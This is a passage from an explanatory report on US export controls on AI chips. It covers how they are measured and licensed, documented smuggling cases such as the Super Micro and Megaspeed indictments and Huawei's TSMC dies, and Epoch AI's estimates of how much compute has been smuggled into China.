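# How controls on AI computing power are circumvented, and what nuclear and hazardous-materials regulation teaches about it

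## What is restricted, and by whom

Governments control AI computing power (compute) through laws and licence rules that limit who may obtain the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and, increasingly, what holders may do with them. The United States has written most of these rules. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China because they can be used for military as well as civilian AI. Buyers have found ways round the restrictions, some criminal and some legal. Regulators of nuclear material, dangerous chemicals and ozone-depleting refrigerants faced similar problems decades earlier, and some of their experience applies to chips.

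### Why governments chose the chip

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. An ordinary processor does a few of these steps at a time. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, and data-centre operators link thousands of these chips to train a single model. Running the finished model takes the same arithmetic in smaller portions, so it uses the same chips.

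Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, but somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power a chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons regulators favour controlling compute: large training runs need buildings that draw a lot of electricity, which makes them detectable; sellers can refuse to supply a customer; and anyone can count operations, which gives a rough proxy for what a model can do.

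The industry is also very concentrated. Nvidia designs the leading chips, and AMD sells competing ones. Nvidia has no factories of its own, so its H200, a successor to the H100, is made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker. The most advanced production depends on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. A government with leverage over these few companies can influence the world's chip supply, though Ansari expects that advantage to shrink as manufacturing spreads. Ansari also sees a weakness in the design of the controls, which assumes that someone can establish where a chip is and who is using it after the sale but provides no way to do so.

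### How the law measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. The H100 performs up to about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so

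TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The limit that BIS set in October 2023 is 4,800, and the H100 exceeds it more than three times over.

Multiplying by bit length makes ratings at different precisions comparable. The H100 performs half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, so the product is the same. If the products differ, the highest one counts. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip, which stops a maker from avoiding the controls by selling several small chips in place of one large one.

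TPP does not measure memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes a considerable difference when running a model for users. Two chips with the same legal rating can therefore be worth quite different amounts to a buyer.

### Licences, lists and foreign-made goods

US law distinguishes between exports, which are shipments out of the United States; re-exports, which go from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which change the user or the use within a single foreign country. Any of these may require a licence, meaning permission from BIS. Whether one is required generally depends on the item's classification, the destination, the end user (whoever finally uses the item) and the end use, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide for companies in the trade by the law firm Morrison Foerster. AI chips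 fall under classification 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090.

How close a licence requirement comes to a ban depends largely on the policy officials use to review applications. They refuse nearly all applications under a presumption of denial, while an applicant has a real chance if they review case by case. BIS imposes civil penalties on violators, and the Justice Department prosecutes those who break the rules wilfully.

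Some licence requirements depend on who the customer is. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive specified goods without a licence. BIS added 143 names in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The list has traditionally covered only the organisations and addresses on it, so a subsidiary with a different name could keep buying. In September 2025 BIS extended it to any firm at least half owned by listed parties, but suspended the change within two months, during trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

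Since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, a law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss many of them. The foreign direct product rule addresses this by applying US export law to certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if they come from a plant with a major component that is itself such a product. For example, two German subsidiaries of the German company Bosch produced sensors and car software with equipment that met this test, and Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would receive them. Bosch therefore needed US licences for these German goods. It had none, and in June 2026 it incurred a penalty of about $36 million.

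American goods still count as American under US export rules after some work abroad. Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, moved assembly and testing of some machines to South Korea after the US government added one of its customers to the Entity List. Its compliance staff reasoned that this work made the machines Korean products. They were applying import law's test for a product's country of origin, which the export rules do not use. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, which Miller & Chevalier describes as twice the value of the transactions and the most the statute allows.

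### The rules since October 2022

BIS introduced the first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. They applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on data exchange, so processing power alone could bring a chip under control. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries and to the foreign branches of companies headquartered in China.

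On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put the whole world under one system. The top tier of countries would have needed no licence, the middle tier would have had a presumption of approval, and the bottom tier, which included China, a presumption of denial. The rule also controlled the weights of certain advanced models, which are the numbers that a model learns in training. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, citing harm to American innovation and to relations with partner countries. The text remained in the regulations for eighteen months while BIS declined to enforce it. A less noticed rule from the same week in January survived. It requires chip factories to presume that a powerful chip from a designer BIS has not approved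 is a controlled AI chip, unless someone shows otherwise.

US policy on individual chips changed direction more than once. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit within the US limits. The administration halted H20 exports in April 2025. It let sales resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy certain stronger chips, including the H200.

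The rule that followed, published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H100 also falls below both limits. An exporter must certify, among other things, that its shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, that American orders will not be delayed, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips over a network. An independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips are exported. Only exports from the United States qualify, so chips from Taiwan bound for China must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff.

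The Chinese government then held up much of the trade. The US official in charge of BIS told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August the first deliveries arrived under import licences, which Chinese officials also grant case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The Chinese government wants its companies to depend less on American technology, even though they are short of compute.

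On 17 November Nvidia said that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. It gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds, citing earlier Reuters reporting, that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. The two figures seem inconsistent, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Earlier sales don't explain the gap, since hardly any of the chips had shipped before July. Either Nvidia has not booked most of that stock as sold, or the count is too high.

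The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. Its stated purpose, in the words of BIS (2026), is to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" in third countries. It also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. In December 2026 the position is as follows:

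- Chips above the limits need a licence for China (which for this purpose includes Hong Kong), for the other countries under a US arms embargo, and for two further groups of countries on BIS's lists.
- They now also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American. The Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, meaning that chips go to someone other than the declared user, as reported by Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.
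- Companies with headquarters or a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau need a licence wherever they take delivery, and outside China and Macau they face a presumption of denial.
- Chips of the H200's class still qualify for case-by-case review when they go from the United States to users in China or Macau. Nvidia has stopped using the route, and the Chinese government restricts what comes in by it.
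- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips will serve a data centre providing large amounts of compute to companies from the embargoed countries.
- The foreign direct product rule for AI chips still applies to shipments to any destination, and chip factories must still vet the designers they work for.

### Having chips and using them

Nearly all of these rules govern possession, meaning who may receive a chip and where, but a smaller body of law governs use. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. A single H100 running at its 8-bit peak would need about 160 years to perform that many operations. Ten thousand H100s would need about six days, and longer in practice, because chips in a real training run fall well short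 of their peak.

A training-compute threshold like this applies no matter who owns the chips, even if the owner acquired them lawfully. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training above a threshold and cloud companies to report very large clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari notes that all such schemes have relied on figures that the companies supply themselves, with no independent instrument to check them.

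A rule on possession fails when a chip ends up with the wrong holder, but a rule on use can fail even if every chip stays at its documented location, because a customer on another continent can use it over a network. American rules have begun to cover this remote access by attaching conditions on use to the sale of the hardware. The January 2026 rule does this by requiring exporters to list the remote users in China, Russia and certain other countries whom a buyer intends to serve.

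### Evasion and avoidance

Getting round a control by breaking the law is evasion. Avoidance means defeating the purpose of a control while obeying its text.

A case the Justice Department announced in November 2025 shows how evasion usually works. According to the indictment, four people used a Florida company called Janford Realtor to buy controlled chips and send them to China through intermediaries. Janford was a front company, a firm that buys on behalf of a hidden customer, and it had no legitimate role in the chip industry. Prosecutors say the defendants falsified export papers and wrote fake contracts naming end users in Malaysia and Thailand, while nearly $4 million arrived by wire from China.

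Nvidia's H20 is an example of avoidance. The company designed the chip to fall within the limits and sold it openly to the customers whose access to compute those limits were meant to restrict. It deceived nobody, and there was no violation to investigate. Officials who disliked the result had to change the rules, which they did in April 2025 before later changing their minds.

The line between the two is sometimes disputed. Chinese companies have for years rented computing power from data centres in other countries, and many operators treated the business as lawful. Alongside the November 2026 rule, BIS made statements about the legal status of these past arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls the statements "significant but contestable". Operators that believed they were within the law may still have to defend that view.

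## How restricted chips reach forbidden buyers

Nvidia sells relatively few AI chips directly to the organisations that use them. Most pass through several companies first, and at each sale someone has to judge whether the customer is genuine. In the documented cases of evasion, buyers or their helpers lied in at least one of these sales.

### The chain of sale

A chip factory, usually one of TSMC's, makes the chip to Nvidia's design. Nvidia sells it to a server maker such as Dell or Super Micro, which typically builds eight chips into each data-centre server. The server maker may sell to the end user or to a distributor, and distributors often supply smaller resellers. Some of the final buyers are cloud companies that rent out their machines, which puts the person running a model one step further down the chain.

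Until November 2026, an American company generally needed no licence to ship AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in China or another restricted country. Sales inside the United States generally needed no licence either. Officials therefore did not review most of these transactions in advance. Sellers did the checking, and much of their information came from the buyer.

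| Step | Who checks | What they check | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factory accepts a chip design | The factory's compliance staff | Whether the chip exceeds the limits and whom it is for | The design files, and the designer's word about the customer |
| Nvidia approves a server maker or a large buyer | Nvidia | Ownership, finances, intended use | Company records and the buyer's answers |
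| A server maker sells to a cloud company or distributor | The server maker's compliance staff | Names on government lists, the declared end user, space to house the machines | Signed statements, leases, occasional site visits |
| A reseller sells on | The reseller | The identity of the next buyer | That buyer's statement, and the reseller's willingness to ask |
| Goods leave the country | Shipping agents, customs officers, BIS | The declared contents, recipient and destination | The exporter's own description, since officers open few boxes |
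| Goods have arrived | Company auditors, sometimes BIS | Whether the machines are at the declared site | Access granted by the holder, a count, serial numbers |

Nvidia can know a great deal about Super Micro but much less about a firm three sales further down the chain. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, relied on this point when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Huang said under oath that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That describes some of the cases quite well, but at least one of the companies now under suspicion was much closer to Nvidia.

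### Super Micro and the replica servers

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The indictment charges them with conspiring to violate export control law, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and the senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

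Nearly everything that follows is what prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the court papers call Company-1, to order servers as though for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, for which neither Super Micro nor the defendants had a licence.

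Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Some news reports mistakenly treat this total as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" went on to China, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least about $510 million worth was sent there. The servers contained Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 chips. The B200 belongs to a newer and more powerful generation than the other two.

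*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. A company that buys thousands of servers needs a building with enough power to run them, so this was an obvious thing to check. Prosecutors allege that Chang helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had the space, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and worked with Company-1's executives to manage what auditors could see. They also allege that Liaw and Chang took steps to have the holds lifted.

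In an August 2025 audit of a warehouse that Company-1 had rented, the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), a secondary account of the court records. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators had filled the site with "dummy" servers, non-working physical copies of Super Micro's machines, and that the real ones were already in China. The team could have detected dummies by switching on a few machines, but not by counting cases and labels.

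The Commerce Department then arranged its own inspection, a post-shipment verification, in which officials visit the declared site to confirm that exported goods are there. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for the inspection by unpacking replicas, moving serial-number stickers onto them and repacking them in Super Micro's boxes. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection, and adds that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The government's inspectors therefore saw much the same evidence as the company's auditors had, at premises the same buyer controlled. Charges followed three months after the inspection.

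Sun has since pleaded guilty, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. According to EconoTimes, the plea agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors request it, and sentencing is set for September 2027. The plea is the strongest support so far for the government's account because a participant has admitted to the conspiracy, but it does not establish what the others did or knew. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 and is awaiting trial. Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, remains at large.

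Super Micro is not a defendant. On the day of the indictment, Supermicro (2026) announced that it had put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later wrote that the company was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the accused had deceived it. Liaw resigned from the board, the company appointed an acting chief compliance officer, and its independent directors began investigating the events and the company's trade compliance programme.

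The prosecutors' account partly supports Liang, because nobody would need to build thousands of replicas to fool a compliance department that was in on the scheme. But if the allegations are true, the person working hardest to defeat the company's checks was a co-founder who sat on its board and was in charge of winning business. A compliance team has limited power to block a very large order that a co-founder wants.

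### The December indictment and Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors replaced the March indictment with a new one. It adds a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who owns several companies, and charges him together with Liaw and Chang. It also names Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that journalists and investigators had been following for more than a year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the defendants acted partly "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers". Oreskovic notes that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially connected Megaspeed with smuggling.

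Shao allegedly paid for Nvidia-equipped servers, coordinated their shipment to China and used front companies so that the orders did not appear to come from Megaspeed or customers in China. Prosecutors say that one of those customers was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, and that one of Shao's own companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes a compliance check that initially worked. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about late February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In July, a month after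 Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers.

The hold applied to the name Megaspeed, so an order from a Japanese company with a clean record would have started the process over with new documents. Only someone who knew of the company's connection to Megaspeed could have stopped the order, and prosecutors say the executive who knew was arranging the sale.

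Company-1 and Megaspeed are probably different firms. Prosecutors date Company-1's busiest known period to April and May 2025, when the server maker Super Micro was already refusing to deal with Megaspeed. If they are different firms, the case involves at least two separate routes through Super Micro.

The new charges have not been tested in court. Shao is a fugitive believed to be in China. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Liaw is still awaiting trial and Chang is still at large. Megaspeed has previously said that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry.

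### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to a report by C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records. Press reports describe this as more than any other company in Southeast Asia. C4ADS also traced Megaspeed's ownership and found a complicated set of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, but it did not establish that they do.

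Sales to Megaspeed would have needed a licence if it had a Chinese parent company. Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed as a prospective customer. According to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026), Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a House committee that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its lack of a clear ownership structure had raised serious concerns in that review.

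Nvidia had itself looked at this buyer, so that testimony is hard to reconcile with the idea that diversion happens three customers away. A firm without revenue that wants billions of dollars' worth of chips must be getting the money from somebody else, and when its ownership is unclear, so is the source of the money. Neither the lack of revenue nor the unclear ownership proves an intention to smuggle, since new cloud companies often start with investors' money and little income. Still, both bore directly on whether the sales needed a licence.

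Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Megaspeed had been importing its hardware for about three years. Fortune reported that Huang told the Senate Nvidia had stopped because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. Huang also said that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of it. Those statements are compatible, because an unopened box doesn't show whether the chips were diverted.

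The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of involvement in the scheme, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law. Huang has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The affair continued after Nvidia blacklisted the company and has added to questions about what Nvidia's leadership knew. The indictment does not accuse the executive of wrongdoing.

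### Buying inside the United States

Some smugglers buy chips from American sellers as an American company, so they don't need a foreign customer. The seller sees a domestic sale, and the buyer later exports the chips and fills in the export paperwork.

Alan Hao Hsu founded his company, Hao Global of Sugar Land, Texas, in 2014. It was inactive until October 2024, when Hsu began buying controlled chips while operating from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. By May 2025, Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, with the help of more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export.

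Both the seller and customs should have caught this. The seller could have asked why a company that had been inactive for ten years and had an empty office needed chips worth more than most universities' computing budgets. Customs officers had shipping papers that misdescribed both the goods and the recipients, so they could have discovered the lie only by opening the boxes or knowing something about the shipper.

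The Texas case was part of Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation that the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* made public in December 2025. By then the authorities had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. They had also charged two other men, whose alleged conduct Hsu's plea does not prove:

- Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, allegedly obtained chips through straw purchasers, people who buy in their own name for someone else. These buyers said that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist, and the export papers described the contents as generic computer parts.
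- Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Chinese IT company. Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled goods for a Hong Kong logistics firm and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After federal officers detained a shipment, Yuan allegedly discussed what story might get it released.

The false labels and the replicas in the Super Micro case were meant to get past different checks. The labels had to fool only someone briefly comparing a box with a form, and only until the goods left the country. Sandkyan was named as the manufacturer, so nobody had to believe it was a real customer.

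Other American cases are similar. Janford Realtor, the Florida front company, had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes. In a Los Angeles case, shipments left with papers for Malaysia or Singapore that looked valid, since neither destination required a licence at the time. Clough (2026) reported in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* that a Chinese national living in southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles federal court in January 2026 to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars".

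The Earthmade case, from October 2026, is larger. Federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly helping to smuggle into China servers with controlled Nvidia components worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. If prosecutors prove that figure, the company moved nearly twice as much as Hao Global admitted to moving or trying to move.

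### An order that Nvidia refused

In a Georgia case that the Justice Department announced on 25 March 2026, prosecutors charged two US citizens and a Hong Kong national with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. According to NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged With Conspiring to Smuggle AI* (2026), the three allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of equipment and named a Thai company as the customer. Nvidia's own staff checked and found that the company knew nothing of the order.

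Nvidia cites the case as evidence that its "due diligence process works well". It told CRN that the would-be smugglers made several attempts but received no chips from the company (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

This claim is fair when somebody uses the name of an uninvolved company. The seller can expose the lie by calling that company, which takes little effort. A call would not have helped with Company-1. If the Super Micro indictment is accurate, the caller would have reached executives who were part of the scheme, and they would have confirmed every order.

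### Evidence from procurement and trade records

Court cases cover only what investigators have found and prosecutors think they can prove. C4ADS instead looked for restricted chips in Chinese government procurement records and in trade data from Southeast Asia.

The procurement records show that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were a small part of contracts worth millions of dollars, and the sellers were companies without Nvidia credentials. Most of the institutions have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. They disclosed the purchases in public records, so they evidently saw little danger in buying banned chips. The US restrictions bind the seller, and a Chinese university breaks no Chinese law by ignoring them.

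C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips in trade data that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. They look like the work of small resellers moving one or two machines at a time.

The three-year total is less than 3 per cent of what prosecutors say left Company-1 for China in about three weeks. This is partly because C4ADS counted a shipment only if the chip appeared explicitly in the records, which would miss servers in unmarked boxes or chips described as computer parts. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low. The records are better evidence of the smaller routes' existence and the countries they cross than of how much passes along them.

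Prosecutors outside the United States have also begun to bring cases. In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had ended up in China, according to EconoTimes.

### Huawei's chips from TSMC

Huawei got around the controls at the start of the supply chain, where chips are made. It designs its own AI processors, the Ascend series, as an alternative to Nvidia's, but it lacked a factory good enough to make them in quantity. The United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019 and in 2020 extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

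Huawei then obtained TSMC's output through front companies. The best known is Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency hardware maker Bitmain. Sophgo was not on the Entity List, and TSMC accepted its orders. The dies TSMC made (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Outside analysts estimate that Huawei obtained about 2.9 million dies this way.

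TSMC had more information than most sellers because it held the design files and could work out how powerful the chip was. But it couldn't tell from the design who would end up using the chip, so it depended on the customer for that. The limits on processing power also offered little protection as long as the factory could accept a designer's account of what a chip was for.

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying its customer Sophgo. TSMC maintains that it has not knowingly supplied Huawei since September 2020, and Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, the same week it introduced the presumption that powerful chips from unapproved designers fall under the controls. Until then, a customer that seemed credible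 only had to say that its chip fell outside them.

### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, a seller or an official compared one document from the buyer with another. Company-1's leases supported its claim to have a data centre, its end-user statements supported its orders, and the stickers on the replicas supported the delivery records. In the scheme alleged against Gong, the export papers described generic computer parts, and the goods no longer carried the Nvidia labels that would have contradicted them. This catches mistakes and careless liars, but a buyer who prepares all the papers can make them agree.

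The checks also tended to stop at the first customer. Super Micro's staff asked whether Company-1 was a plausible buyer and Megaspeed an acceptable one, but they had no independent information about where the machines went next or who was behind a Japanese company's order. The law encourages this to some extent, because a seller's liability depends largely on what it knew or had reason to know.

Much of the decisive evidence came from outside the seller's own checks. TechInsights found the TSMC die by opening a product that anyone could buy. Surveillance cameras recorded the work on the replica servers four months after an audit had counted them as real. Federal officers detained shipments in the Gatekeeper investigation. Journalists had reported on Megaspeed's imports more than a year before the company appeared in an indictment.

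This record is biased, because a scheme that a seller stops early seldom leads to a prosecution. Company compliance departments may well prevent a good deal of smuggling that never becomes public. Among the known cases, though, the clearest successes came when Nvidia's staff looked beyond the paperwork, by asking the Thai company about its supposed order and asking Megaspeed to open its boxes.

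## How much computing power gets through

No government publishes a count of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the total from the cases that have come to light. They add up the known cases, reduce the sum for chips that may never have reached China, and divide by the share of all smuggling that they think somebody detects:

total = (alleged amount × share that arrived) ÷ share detected

The alleged amount comes from court records and news reports. The share detected is largely a guess, and it affects more than anything else the estimate of how much computing power gets through.

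*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI hardware, gives the most detailed estimate of how much computing power has been smuggled into China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured by peak 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5.

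### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI collected twelve alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that clearly failed. They total about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s, and two cases make up almost 90 per cent of that computing power. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents. The $2.5 billion of servers held about 80,000 chips, and the researchers treat half of these as B200s, equal to 2.5 H100s each, and count the rest as one H100 each. Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000 H100-equivalents. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, which leaves 50,000 missing.

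Missing chips may not be in China, so the model uses a range of zero to 50,000 for the number that Megaspeed diverted. For Super Micro it uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, because prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China but give a figure for only some of them. The model then applies a general discount, with a median of 20 per cent, to account for false or exaggerated reports.

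The middle of each range gives a version simple enough to work by hand:

| | Alleged H100-equivalents | Share kept | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | 75% | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 55,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| Sum | 282,000 | | 191,000 |
| After the general discount | | 80% | 153,000 |

The last step is to divide 153,000 by the detection rate:

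| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

At 80 per cent the total is lower than the original sum of allegations, because the discounts remove more than the undetected smuggling adds.

Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate for chip smuggling is about 25 per cent. The main text gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a note gives 10 to 60 per cent. The median draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which have detection rates of about 25 and 33 per cent respectively. The researchers expect chip smuggling to be detected more often than drug smuggling because it leaves financial records, and one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments.

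The comparison with tax is limited because tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers in depth and learn how much their ordinary checks miss, but nobody has audited a random sample of chip buyers. Using a single detection rate also ignores the size of schemes, and large ones may well be easier to detect. In the hand calculation, a rate of 25 per cent implies about 460,000 undetected H100-equivalents, as much as five more schemes the size of the discounted Super Micro case. If investigators instead find half of the volume that moves in very large schemes and a tenth of the rest, the same evidence gives a total of about 500,000.

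### Counting sellers inside China

Smuggled chips also have to reach a user, usually through dealers in China. These dealers can advertise fairly openly because selling the chips doesn't break Chinese law. Epoch AI therefore made a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each typically selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through dealers whom a reporter could find.

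The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about 75 dealers selling some 1,560 chips each in 2024, or 117,000 in total. Dividing by 0.82 raises this to about 143,000. The full model gives a higher figure, 169,000, because a few very large dealers raise the average.

The sales figures come from Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In the news reports they collected, the average dealer sold about 200 chips a year, the bottom of the range. They set the top much higher because reporters also found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. If every dealer sold 200 a year, the total for 2024 would be about 15,000, so most of the estimate depends on how many large dealers there are.

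The diversion model has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, below the 612,000 calculated by hand, probably because the full model discounts individual cases more heavily. The dealer model has a median of 700,000. The published median for the combination, which gives more weight to diversion, is 660,000, higher than the roughly 600,000 one might expect from that weighting.

The combined median is higher because the researchers averaged random draws from two models, each with a long tail of very high values. Suppose each model could produce only 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million, with equal probability. The median of each is 500,000. But if you average one draw from each, the nine possible pairs have a median of 650,000, because a draw of 1 million raises the average more than a draw of 300,000 lowers it. The increase comes from the arithmetic, not from extra evidence of smuggling.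 Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging raises the median and narrows the interval. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty about detection.

### Other estimates

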